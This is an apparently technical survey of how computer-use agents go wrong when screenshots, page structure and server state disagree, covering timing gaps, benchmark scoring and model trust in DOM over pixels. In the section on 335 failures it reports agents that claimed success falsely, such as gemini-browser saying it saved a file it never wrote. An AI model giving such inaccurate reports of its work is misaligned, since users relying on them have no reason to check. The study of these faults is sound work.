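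The model's thinking takes up most of the time between screenshot and click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. In the example, only 90 of the 6,600 milliseconds separate the DOM copy from the screenshot. Changes are more likely to fall in that interval than if they were spread evenly over time, because pages change most just after they load or after a click, which is also when agents tend to take their snapshots.

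### What changes in the meantime

Late-loading content is the simplest case. *The bitter lesson for web agents*, a blog post by Yutori, which makes a vision-based agent, describes a basketball score on nba.com. The server first sends HTML with only an empty placeholder for the score. A script requests the score a couple of hundred milliseconds later, and the browser may reuse the response for ten seconds. An agent that reads the first HTML finds no score, and one that reads the page during a game could get a slightly outdated score.

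An element's position and appearance can keep changing during an animation. If a 400-pixel-wide menu slides in at a steady speed over 300 milliseconds, its bounding box is still 267 pixels from its final position after 100 milliseconds. Playwright's check that a box has stopped moving would detect this before a click, but it would miss a menu that fades in without moving, because the box is already in its final place while the menu is still almost invisible.

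For long lists, many sites keep only the rows near the viewport in the DOM. Suppose a customer has 1,000 past orders, the window has room for 15, and the site keeps 25 in the DOM. An agent asked how many orders there are could answer 15 from the screenshot, 25 from the DOM or 1,000 from the server's data. Some sites also reuse row elements as the user scrolls, so the element that held order 12 may now hold order 40.

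This affects agents that act on elements by reference. Normally a reference is safer than coordinates, because the tool looks up the element's position when it clicks. In the delivery notice example, a reference to the trowel's button would still lead to that button after the list moved, but in a list that reuses its rows, clicking by reference could open the wrong order.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, sort timing failures by the point at which the agent's response goes wrong:

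- **Missed:** something relevant disappears before the agent observes it, such as a brief error message.
- **Stale:** newer information reaches the agent's software in time, but the agent still acts on an older observation.
- **Invalidated:** the action is right when the agent commits to it, but the page changes before the click arrives.
- **Late:** the click arrives after the opportunity has gone.

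In one test, a banner moved a button two seconds after the page appeared. The click the model chose from the first screenshot missed in all 100 trials. When the software updated the click's position from a newer screenshot, without running the model again, all 100 succeeded. The model took equally long in both cases, so the outdated position caused the misses.

Running the model again on a newer screenshot works only if the page then stays still. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials when a login code on the page changed once. With a slowly moving balloon, the original click hit every time, but the extra delay from a second run made every trial fail. Updating the position is much faster, but Chen and Wang's updates are specific to each task. A new position also wouldn't help with the sold-out trowel, where the agent has to reconsider what to do.

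### Waiting longer and checking again

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) measured how often timing problems occur on 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. With a large model and the benchmark's usual fixed pauses, 9.6% of steps used a screenshot taken before the screen was ready. In 17.4% of steps, a screen change invalidated the action before the agent carried it out.

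Their remedy is a small model that continuously monitors the screen and can interrupt the agent's thinking, cancel an outdated action, or end a wait as soon as the screen is ready. This cut the two rates to 2.6% and 8.3%, but the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, well within the variation between runs, so most of the outdated actions on these fairly static tasks probably did no lasting harm. On 49 web tasks where the page kept changing, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

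Most agents wait for a fixed time after each action. Su and colleagues found waits from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. Long waits slow agents down. *WaitLens* (2026) examined 468 clicks by agents that test apps for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, on slow devices and networks. Fixed waits took 42.3% of the running time, and 62.9% of that waiting, an average of 12.58 seconds per click, came after the screen was ready.

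A longer wait before the screenshot also does not catch changes that happen while the model plans, so the agent has to check the page again just before it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten popular open-source browser agents and found that acting on outdated assumptions was widespread. The paper's fix monitors the DOM and layout during planning, then validates the page immediately before the action.

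The check has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Xu's version compares pixels around the target before each click. When Su and colleagues ran it on the changing web tasks, the success rate was 33.3%, compared with 39.5% without it. They attribute much of the loss to live dashboards, where the check treated harmless updates as reasons to cancel a click.

### The 335 failures in open-source agents

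Shao and colleagues' study of 40 open-source agents shows what happens when an agent's information does not match the live interface. It covers 335 confirmed failures in the tools that connect models to interfaces.

The researchers began with about 2,000 problem reports on GitHub and narrowed them to 208 candidates. For reports that developers had closed, they looked for discussions and fixes that identified the fault. For open reports, they tried to reproduce the fault by running 62 tasks 20 times each. This confirmed 99 failures. They then looked for each failure in the other 39 agents and counted every further case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335. The total therefore gives a good idea of how widely agents share these faults, but not of how often users run into them.

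| Cause | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | 26.3% | The agent's information about the interface is missing, wrong or outdated |
| State transition | 55.5% | The software goes ahead with a step that is invalid or makes no progress |
| Synchronisation | 18.2% | The reported status no longer matches the interface or the resources available |

LaVague's rejection of a partly covered widget, described earlier, belongs to the state representation group. The group also includes a failure in SeeAct, a web agent that never found a table column called "topics" because the column was out of view and the agent did not detect that the table scrolled sideways.

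The synchronisation share includes other faults besides outdated snapshots. Judging by the averages that Shao and colleagues give for each type of fault, only about 11 of the 61 synchronisation failures involved feedback that came at the wrong time, and the other 50 or so involved problems such as crashed windows and expired sessions. In one of the 11, an agent called cua reported a key press as successful before the screen had changed, so its next observation still showed the old state. Skyvern, a web agent outside the original 40, had a similar fault in a function that marked every action as completed without checking the page again.

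In 119 cases (36%), the agent did the wrong thing without stopping or giving an error. For example, a web agent called gemini-browser reported saving a file that it had not written, and someone relying on that report would have no reason to check.

Agents that read only structure failed more often when planning the next step, because they mistook DOM snapshots for evidence of progress. A long DOM full of relevant text can look like progress even if the last click did nothing. Agents that read only screenshots failed more often at observing the interface and carrying out actions. Only six of the 40 agents were structure-only, so their failures could partly reflect how those six were written.

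Taking a snapshot can change the page. In the desktop agent computer_use_ootb, the screenshot tool closed a dropdown menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent saw a closed menu, reopened it, took another screenshot, and repeated this indefinitely.

### When the server and the page disagree

An agent can avoid some of these problems by reading the data that a website's server sends, which may be more exact than the page. Yutori gives an example from an online shop that sells cubes of osmium, a metal. The server's data showed zero stock for one size, but the HTML of the size menu listed that size like any other. Scripts on the page added the "Sold Out" label. ChatGPT wrongly reported that the cube was available, while an agent reading either the server's data or the screen could have answered correctly.

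But the same data also gave a stock level of 10 for another item, a number that was not in the menu's HTML. A server often sends more data than the page displays. Scripts may round a number, hide it, wait before showing it, or fail with an error, so a server response only shows what the page could have displayed.

Suppose a user asks an agent to increase an order from one £12 trowel to two. The order summary comes from a response that the browser keeps in its cache, a store of recent responses, for 60 seconds:

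| Time | Event | Saved total | Total on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The page loads and the browser caches the summary | £12 | £12 |
| 20 s | The agent adds a trowel, and the server saves the change | £24 | £12 |
| 21 s | The page asks for the summary again and gets the cached copy | £24 | £12 |
| 65 s | The page asks again and gets a new copy | £24 | £24 |

At 21 seconds, the task has succeeded, but the user still sees £12. An agent that read the server's reply and reported "the page now shows £24" would be wrong. The screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree would all show £12, so comparing them would not reveal the saved total. An agent that relied on any of them might decide the change had failed and add a third trowel.

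*Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) reports that agents saved the same record twice when they could not see their earlier work. Abrich's company, OpenAdapt.AI, makes software that checks agents' actions. In the first tests, agents that restarted after a crash saved a duplicate in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Those agents received only form controls and links, without the page's text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. In a new test that gave agents the visible text and a place for notes, none of 32 runs produced a duplicate. Abrich withdrew the original result as evidence for the company's software. Several other conditions changed between the tests, so the page text may not explain the whole improvement.

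The opposite mismatch occurs when a page shows a change before the server has accepted it. Developers do this to make a site feel faster. Suppose the agent changes the delivery date to Friday:

| Time | Event | Saved date | Date on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The agent clicks "Save", and the page shows "Delivery changed to Friday" | Monday | Friday |
| 300 ms | The agent takes a screenshot and concludes that the task is done | Monday | Friday |
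| 800 ms | The server rejects the change because Friday is full | Monday | Friday |
| 850 ms | The page restores the old date and shows an error | Monday | Monday |

The screenshot correctly records what the user saw at 300 milliseconds, but the task failed. If the developer forgot to handle the rejection, "Friday" could stay on the screen until the user reloads the page. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives a similar example in which a changed date on an airline booking screen does not prove that the airline's systems have processed the change.

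### Which evidence answers which question

These examples involve two separate questions, whether the task succeeded and what the user sees, and the answer to each depends on when someone asks.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the server save the change? | The saved record | A success message on the page |
| What does the user see now? | A current screenshot of the user's viewport | The database or a server response |
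| What will the user see on returning? | A screenshot after reopening the page in the user's browser | A screenshot from before |

An agent often has no access to the database, so Abrich proposes a series of increasingly strong checks. The agent can look for errors and the saved values on the same screen, reopen the record, open it in a separate browser session, or query the site's records directly if the site allows it. Reopening the record would show that the delivery date was still Monday. But if the browser reused the cached £12, the agent might wrongly conclude that the trowel order had failed. A separate session avoids the user's browser cache, although the server may also have a cache.

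A single screenshot is weak evidence that a task succeeded, even for a program designed to judge it. Abrich tested a small vision model on 120 recorded desktop runs, 57 of which had failed without an error. Given a failed run and a successful one, the model would pick out the failure 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. A larger model might do better, but not when the evidence is off the screen. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshots all look correct, although it types the right formula into a spreadsheet and then closes the window before saving the file.

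The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) prefer evidence from the state of the environment and task records, followed by before-and-after screenshots, the results of actions, the agent's final answer, and its notes. That order suits judging whether a task succeeded, but screenshots should come first when judging what the user sees.

### How the choice changes benchmark scores

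Benchmarks for web agents differ in what they check. WorkArena, a set of office tasks, checks saved records in the business platform ServiceNow. WebArena checks answers, web addresses and the state of the DOM. *ComponentBench* (2026) counts a selection only after the agent has committed it, for example by clicking "Apply", and *WebPageBench* (2026) checks events that the interface records during the run. For tasks that change something, *LoWAgent* (2026) requires both the database records and the final page to be correct.

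*LiveUIBench* shows how much this choice can matter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiveUIBench*, had models create small apps for tasks such as shopping and reminders, then carry out a series of requests through them. They checked whether the right service operations had taken place and whether the displayed result was correct. The results for the 10,185 episodes with both checks were:

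| | Display check passed | Display check failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Service check passed** | 2,903 | 2,305 |
| **Service check failed** | 1,351 | 3,626 |

The two checks gave different verdicts in 3,656 episodes (36%). Scoring only the service operations would give a pass rate of 51%, scoring only the display 42%, and requiring both 29%.

In one episode, a user switched between alarms for early and late shifts. The service checks passed, but the app didn't show which alarm was active. In another, a user asked to set a sensor's priority to medium. The app showed "Normal", which passed the display check, but the saved priority was low and stayed low after the app reopened.

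Models both generated and ran these apps, so the disagreement is probably less common on established websites. The service checks also can't fully confirm success, because they cover recorded calls and changes but not the meaning of every saved value.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong, 16 because the benchmark rejected a valid result and 7 because the task was broken. WorkArena's record checks produced no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, while WebArena's checks produced 5 in 23.

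This doesn't prove that checking a database is always better. WebArena's five errors came from matching the text of answers too strictly, not from looking at the page. OSWorld, which checks the final state of files and applications, wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs because the agents had reached a valid result in a way that its checks didn't allow for. Dong and colleagues also reviewed only failures, so they could not find cases where a benchmark passed an agent even though the page showed the wrong result.

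Their audit does show that screenshots help when reviewing a verdict. Two AI models judged the runs from the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Without the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. They also recognised fewer valid results that had been wrongly rejected. The count fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

Checking an application's state directly can still be a more reliable way to judge task success than having a model review the run. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge agreed on 95. The difference was larger for software such as developer tools, where much of the evidence was not on the screen at the end.

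Judges that rely on screenshots can also miss successes in tasks that only require finding information. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined runs that a mainly screenshot-based judge had marked as failures. About 42% of the runs that had actually succeeded had key evidence in the DOM that was missing from the screenshots. Crediting those answers makes sense if the task was to find a fact, but a user watching the screen might never have seen that fact.

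## Which source agents believe when structure and pixels disagree

About a quarter of the agents that Shao and colleagues examined read both a screenshot and the page's structure, and the two can conflict. On the shop's sold-out page, the button is labelled "Email me when it's back" in the screenshot and "Add to basket" in the accessibility tree, so the agent must choose one before it can act.

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured which answer models choose when they read a graphical user interface (GUI). The models usually read the screen correctly when they had only the screenshot. When they also had the structure, they often switched to the wrong answer it contained.

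### Changing one source at a time

The study uses 735 test items, or probes, each with a real screenshot, a piece of structure such as a DOM or an accessibility tree, and a multiple-choice question about one element. In one probe, a control reads "Reservations" on the screen. The researchers changed its text in the DOM to "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page, but left the screenshot unchanged. A model follows the pixels if it answers "Reservations" and the structure if it answers "Budget Truck".

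The researchers gave the models several versions of a probe:

| What the model receives | What its answer shows |
|---|---|
| Screenshot and matching structure | Whether it can answer the question at all |
| Screenshot only | Whether it can read the screen |
| Structure only | Whether it can read the structure |
| Original screenshot and altered structure | Which source it follows |
| Altered screenshot and original structure | Whether a change in the pixels changes its answer |
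| Neither source | What it guesses |

Only one source changes at a time, so a different answer must come from that change. The correct answer is always what the screen shows.

The researchers edited the structure in 230 probes, of which 120 are about text on web pages, 50 about icons and other controls in phone apps, and 60 about buttons in desktop programs. Another 225 probes use unedited mismatches from 38 live websites. The remaining 280 come from phone apps, and 250 of those are about elements that may no longer be on the screen.

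The main results come from four fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B, InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B. The researchers also ran 310 of the probes on three OpenAI models in June 2026. They treat those results only as supporting evidence because OpenAI can change the model behind a name, which might make an exact repeat impossible.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

A model might give the structure's answer simply because it can't read the screen. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), which counts only the probes that the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone:

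```text
PFG = F / C

C = probes answered correctly from the screenshot alone
F = probes in C where the model gives the structure's answer
    when it has both the screenshot and the altered structure
```

Suppose a researcher changes the DOM text of ten buttons on the shop's site and gets these results:

| Buttons | Answer from the screenshot alone | Answer from both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Correct | Correct |
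| 6 to 8 | Correct | The DOM's text |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | The DOM's text |

The model read eight of the ten buttons correctly but then followed the DOM on three of those eight, a gap of 3/8, or about 0.38. Overall, it followed the DOM on five of the ten buttons, but for two of those, the cause may have been a failure to read the button correctly.

A model could also pass the screenshot test by guessing a button's text from the rest of the page, so the researchers repeated the test on the four open models with a tight crop of the element instead of the whole screenshot. The gaps on web text changed by at most 0.06.

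### Results on edited web pages

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Followed the altered structure | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| gpt-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

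All seven models could read most of the text, with accuracy between 0.85 and 0.93. But even the best one gave the answer found in the page structure for 30% of the text it had read correctly, and the worst did so for 75%. A larger model was not necessarily better. Qwen3-VL-30B has about four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its gap was more than twice as large.

Two people did a similar task on 120 of the edited probes, 40 each from websites, phone apps and desktop programs. They followed the structure only 3% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the people were asked to pick the value on the screen and could answer "cannot tell", while the models weren't told which source to trust.

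The models did better with phone controls such as icons and switches. Five of the seven followed the pixels on 80% to 98% of these probes when the structure described the control as text. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers trained to operate interfaces using lists of elements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training teaches a model to rely on structure, although a single model is weak evidence for that.

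### Outdated values and descriptive labels on live pages

Edited pages might contain stranger conflicts than real pages do, so the researchers also ran a program that looked for mismatches on live websites. It found 55 ARIA labels and 105 `title` attributes that differed from the visible text, as well as 65 outdated values. To find the outdated values, the program saved the DOM, waited, and then took a screenshot, by which time a price ticker, clock or counter had changed. Agents' own tools can leave a similar delay between saving the DOM and taking the screenshot.

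Two annotators who saw only the screenshots confirmed the on-screen text for 182 of the 225 elements. These annotators seem to have been AI models, whereas people checked the phone elements discussed below. On the confirmed elements, the open models followed the structure this often:

| Model | ARIA labels (48 probes) | `title` attributes (92) | Outdated values (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
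| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The models rarely confused a descriptive label with the text on the screen. One likely reason is that the DOM usually contains both, so a model that relies on the DOM can still find the right answer there. An outdated DOM, however, contains only the old value, which looks as plausible as the new one.

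The figures for outdated values are rough because the 42 probes come from only 11 sites. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about 0.25 to 0.53, and it would be wider if it accounted for similarities among probes from the same site. The figures also don't measure how often agents encounter such conflicts, because the program searched specifically for them.

The screenshot was always the newer source in this test. If an agent's tool takes the screenshot first and the DOM afterwards, the DOM has the more recent price, and a model that relies on it may be right about what the user sees now. The agent's software could give the model the order in which it took the two snapshots.

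### Elements that are no longer on the screen

The structure of a phone app can also list elements that are missing from the screen. Zhang and colleagues found examples in CLAY, a dataset introduced in *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022). Human workers compared the structures of 59,555 Android screens with their screenshots and flagged mismatched elements as invalid. They found at least one on 37.4% of the screens. According to Zhang and colleagues, 10.6% of all elements in the dataset were invalid.

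"Invalid" also covers badly aligned bounding boxes and greyed-out elements behind a dialog, which a user can still see, so these figures don't measure how many elements are invisible. Li and colleagues had also removed many invisible or completely covered elements before the workers began, so the original structures were worse than the figures suggest. The screens come from a collection published in 2017, and current apps may differ.

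Zhang and colleagues selected 250 elements that CLAY marked as invalid or in the background. Two people checked the screenshots and agreed that 114 of them, or 46%, were really absent. The models then had to say whether each of the 114 was visible:

| Model | Noticed the absence from the screenshot alone | Said "visible" when given both sources | Said "visible" after noticing the absence |
|---|---|---|---|
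| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The last column is equivalent to the Perception-Fusion Gap. From the screenshot alone, InternVL3-8B correctly identified 88 elements as missing, but it labeled 93% of them visible when also given the page structure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed more than half of the absences even without the structure, so its score of 0.99 partly reflects poor vision.

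Qwen3-VL-30B almost always relied on the screenshot here, although it was one of the worst models at reading altered text. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that ignores missing elements will also ignore outdated prices.

### Tracing the error to one copied value

To find out which part of the structure misled the models, the researchers blanked out small pieces of it. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Setting those numbers to zero removes that piece's meaning but leaves the rest of the text in place. In the "Reservations" example, they would blank out only "Budget Truck".

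When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed a web page's structure over the on-screen text, blanking out the wrong value in the structure changed its answer back to the on-screen text in 63% of cases. Blanking out the same amount of randomly chosen structure did so in only 3%, so the model was copying that specific value. The figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B. InternVL3-8B usually kept its wrong answer even without the value, so copying explains only part of its error.

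Blanking out the wrong value made almost no difference in the desktop probes, which asked whether a button was an icon or a text label. The flip rate was 5%, compared with 4% for blanking out random text.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, found a similar pattern when an image conflicted with a model's general knowledge. A model shown a blue banana might call it yellow. They could detect the image's colour in the internal signals of ten models about as easily when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so the models had encoded the colour but didn't use it.

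OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to gpt-5.4's embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues changed its prompt instead. On web text, gpt-5.4 followed the structure at these rates:

| Change to the prompt | Followed the structure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Shorter structure | 0.58 |
| Accessibility information only | 0.54 |
| Screenshot placed first | 0.24 |
| Wrong value deleted | 0.14 |
| Screenshot named as the authoritative source | 0.10 |
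| Structure labelled as outdated | 0.08 |

Shortening or reformatting the structure had little effect, but putting the screenshot first cut the rate by more than half. The size of gpt-5.4's gap therefore depends heavily on the order of the prompt's contents. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), a study of conflicts between text and images or speech, warns that an apparent preference for text can partly reflect the order of the two sources.

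Structure is still useful when the pixels are hard to read. In another test, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screen, and two models answered correctly only 54% and 59% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Adding accurate structure raised this to 95% and 100%. But when the structure was wrong, they repeated its incorrect value 84% and 92% of the time.

### Clicking by position, number or name

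A wrong belief about a button matters most when the agent clicks it. The researchers tested this case in two test environments for agents, using simple web tasks from MiniWoB++ and stock Android apps in AndroidWorld. The model received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and centre coordinates, and had to click the element with a given label.

For the conflict, the researchers swapped the text of two entries in the list. Suppose the shop's "Save" button is on the left of the screen and "Cancel" is on the right:

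| List entry | Coordinates | Text on screen | Text in the altered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100,300) | Save | Cancel |
| 2 | (300,300) | Cancel | Save |

A model that follows the pixels answers "1", and one that follows the structure answers "2". Three open models picked the wrong element on 91% to 100% of such probes, but made mistakes on at most 5% when the list and screen agreed.

The format of the model's answer affects this result. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same Android screens, the researchers changed only how the model had to name its target:

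| Form of the answer | Followed the structure under conflict | Wrong clicks under conflict | Wrong clicks without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Element identifier | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| List number | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Text label | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The 0.98 for text labels is weak evidence of what the model believed. A model that correctly saw "Save" on the left would answer "Save", and software that looked up that name in the altered list would click the button on the right. If the model answers with a list number instead, it can still choose the correct button, but only by matching the coordinates to the screenshot and ignoring the names.

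Coordinates avoid this problem, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed on 43% of probes even when structure and pixels agreed. Models designed to give coordinates did better. On the web tasks, UGround-7B made errors on only 5% of conflict probes and Aguvis-7B on 11%. On the Android screens, the rates were 36% for UGround-7B and 20% for Aguvis-7B.

Agents that answer with coordinates can still depend on page structure if their prompt includes a list of elements. The researchers added an entry to this list for an element that was nowhere on the screen, then asked the model to click it. When answering with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the false entry in 84% of cases and OS-Atlas-7B in all of them. The entry included the requested name and a position the model could copy.

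### When the first click is wrong

An agent might recover from a wrong click if the next screen shows the mistake. To test this, the researchers ran MiniWoB++ tasks of up to six clicks and altered the structure only at the first step, so that it matched the screen from then on.

When page structure and pixels agreed, three open models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks. When the two conflicted at the first step, the models completed only 21% to 29%. When a model began by following the wrong structure, it recovered in 41% to 63% of the tasks that normally took one click, but in at most 3% of those that took two or more.

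This doesn't mean that one misread label will ruin almost any long task. The experiment used only 62 different runs per model, and 30 of them involved pressing buttons in a fixed order, where one wrong press can spoil the sequence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to agents taking a path they couldn't recover from. Recovery might be more common on the shop's site, where an agent that added the wrong tool to the basket could remove it, though it would have more trouble after submitting the order.

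### Comparing four arms

Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies with an unprotected agent on the same web tasks:

- **Baseline:** the model chooses an element from the list without any extra help.
- **Pixel-priority prompt:** the instructions tell the model to trust the screenshot over the structure.
- **Certificate check:** before the click, the software crops the screenshot around the chosen element and asks whether it shows the target. If the answer is no, the agent refuses to click.
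- **Consistency gate:** the software makes the same check, but if it fails, it looks through the other elements for one whose pixels show the target.

In the example with the swapped buttons, the baseline agent would click "Cancel" while trying to click "Save". The certificate check would detect "Cancel" in the crop and stop. The consistency gate would go on to check the left button, find "Save" and click it.

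The table shows the ranges for the four open models when the researchers swapped the text in the list:

| Arm | Failed to click the right element | Clicked the element named by the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96–1.00 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Pixel-priority prompt | 0.95–1.00 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Certificate check | 0.96–1.00 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Consistency gate | 0.56–0.75 | 0.28–0.43 |

The prompt had almost no effect, although a similar instruction had cut gpt-5.4's gap from 0.51 to 0.05 when the model only had to report the text on the screen. A model can report "Save" from the screenshot alone, but to click by number it must use the list, where "Save" is next to the wrong number.

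A separate test with gpt-5.4 suggests that a correct belief about an element's text isn't enough for an agent to click the right element. The model first stated the element's text and then tried to find it in an altered list. When its stated belief matched the structure, it clicked the wrong element 65% of the time. When its belief matched the pixels, this fell to 26%, but the other 74% of attempts ended with "not found", so it never clicked the right one.

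The researchers also tested the two instructions on different models, the successful one on gpt-5.4 and the unsuccessful one only on open models, which may be worse at following such instructions. In earlier experiments with photographs, *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a small open model to focus on the image instead of the text reduced its preference for text only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%.

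The certificate check prevented many wrong clicks, but it blocked action on 59% to 77% of the conflict probes, so task completion didn't improve. It also blocked some correct clicks, which raised the error rate to as much as 48% on the Android screens when there was no conflict.

The consistency gate was the only remedy that reduced both wrong clicks and failed tasks. In another test, where the list contained an outdated element that wasn't on the screen, the gate cut clicks on that element from 69–95% to 3–7%. But it still failed on more than half of the swapped-text probes, and it averaged 1.8 to 2.0 extra model queries per action. Most real pages would probably need fewer, because the gate searches for another element only after a check fails.

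The gate did worse on Android screens, which have more elements to search. It needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action there, and the models still failed on 68% to 94% of the conflict probes. The gate also relies on the list's coordinates, so it will crop the wrong pixels if a bounding box is in the wrong place.

### Other tasks and newer models

How often GPT-4o follows page structure over a conflicting screenshot varies widely between tests. In Zhang and colleagues' test on web text, it followed the structure 72% of the time. In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues used 2,500 web pages and asked models to identify a website's brand from its HTML and a screenshot. They added misleading brand names to the HTML, as a fraudulent site might do. When the two sources led to different answers, GPT-4o followed the HTML less than 1% of the time.

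Several differences between the tasks could explain this. A page's logo, colours and layout can all identify a brand, while a price or button label may appear only once and in small type. Deng and colleagues also warned the models that the text might contain errors, but even so, some of the open models followed the misleading HTML about 60% of the time.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a more general explanation. They gave four small open models conflicting text and images, then made each source harder to read. A simple formula predicted the models' preferences well:

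```text
preference for the text's answer =
      text weight  × strength of text evidence
    + image weight × strength of image evidence
    + preference before seeing either
```

Evidence counts as positive if it supports the text's answer and negative if it supports the image's. Suppose the text evidence is 4 with a weight of 1, the image evidence is -2.5 with a weight of 1.2, and the model had no earlier preference. The weighted total is 4 - 3 = 1, so the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight. Barua and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like blind trust in text occurs because the text is stronger evidence.

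They didn't test interfaces, but the same explanation could apply. The model gets an exact string from the DOM, but in a screenshot it has to find and read a few small words among many others. The four open models read web text slightly better from a tight crop than from the full screenshot, with accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93.

No one seems to have published a replication of Zhang and colleagues' study, or a comparable test on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest results on newer models come from *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026), which paired charts with written reports that gave different numbers. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash changed their answers more when the researchers blurred the chart than when they garbled the report. On arithmetic problems, GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. These tests measure how models respond when one source becomes hard to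 read, so they don't show how often either model would believe an outdated DOM.

The problem still matters because agents continue to combine the two sources. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes CUA Driver, a tool for operating computers that returns the accessibility tree and a screenshot together by default. Other developers use only screenshots, as does the main test in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents on computers and phones.

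## What happens when agents test the pages they build

A coding agent that writes a web page usually tests it before handing it over. It opens the page in a browser and runs scripts that return positions, texts and styles. If a result seems wrong, it edits the code and runs the scripts again. If everything seems right, it declares the page finished. Suppose an agent builds the shop's page, with a pair of icons in the corner, and its scripts return this:

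```text
"Add to basket": visible = true, 110 × 22 pixels
icons 1 and 2: boxes overlap by 8 × 48 pixels
```

Both lines are accurate, but either can mislead the agent. It may pass the page even though the cookie banner covers the button, or move the icons apart even though their overlap is invisible, as were 79% of the collisions in the ReDeCheck studies.

### Testing 102 generated applications

*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find bugs in AI-generated pages. Its benchmark, CATTest, contains 102 applications, including shops, dashboards and games. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote each one in a single pass using Claude Opus 4.6 and was not allowed to run or test it. People and several AI models then searched the applications and confirmed 190 bugs in 79 of them, leaving 23 with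 no known bugs. The researchers edited out faults too slight to judge consistently, such as offsets of a few pixels, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether agents can find barely visible defects.

The agent under test gets a short guide to the application and can write any Playwright script. After each turn, it receives a new screenshot and whatever the script returned. It can also request the accessibility tree. At the end, it gives a list of bugs and a pass-or-fail verdict.

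Hong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in three ways:

| How the agent tested | Known bugs found | Reports that were correct | Bug-free apps it failed (of 23) | Faulty apps it passed (of 79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser scripts and screenshots | 42.57% | 38.30% | 12 | 5 |
| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots | 32.94% | 27.83% | 14 | 4 |
| Code review alone | 35.87% | 10.60% | 23 | 1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' published accuracy, precision and recall. Code review failed 101 of the 102 applications, and the one it passed had bugs.

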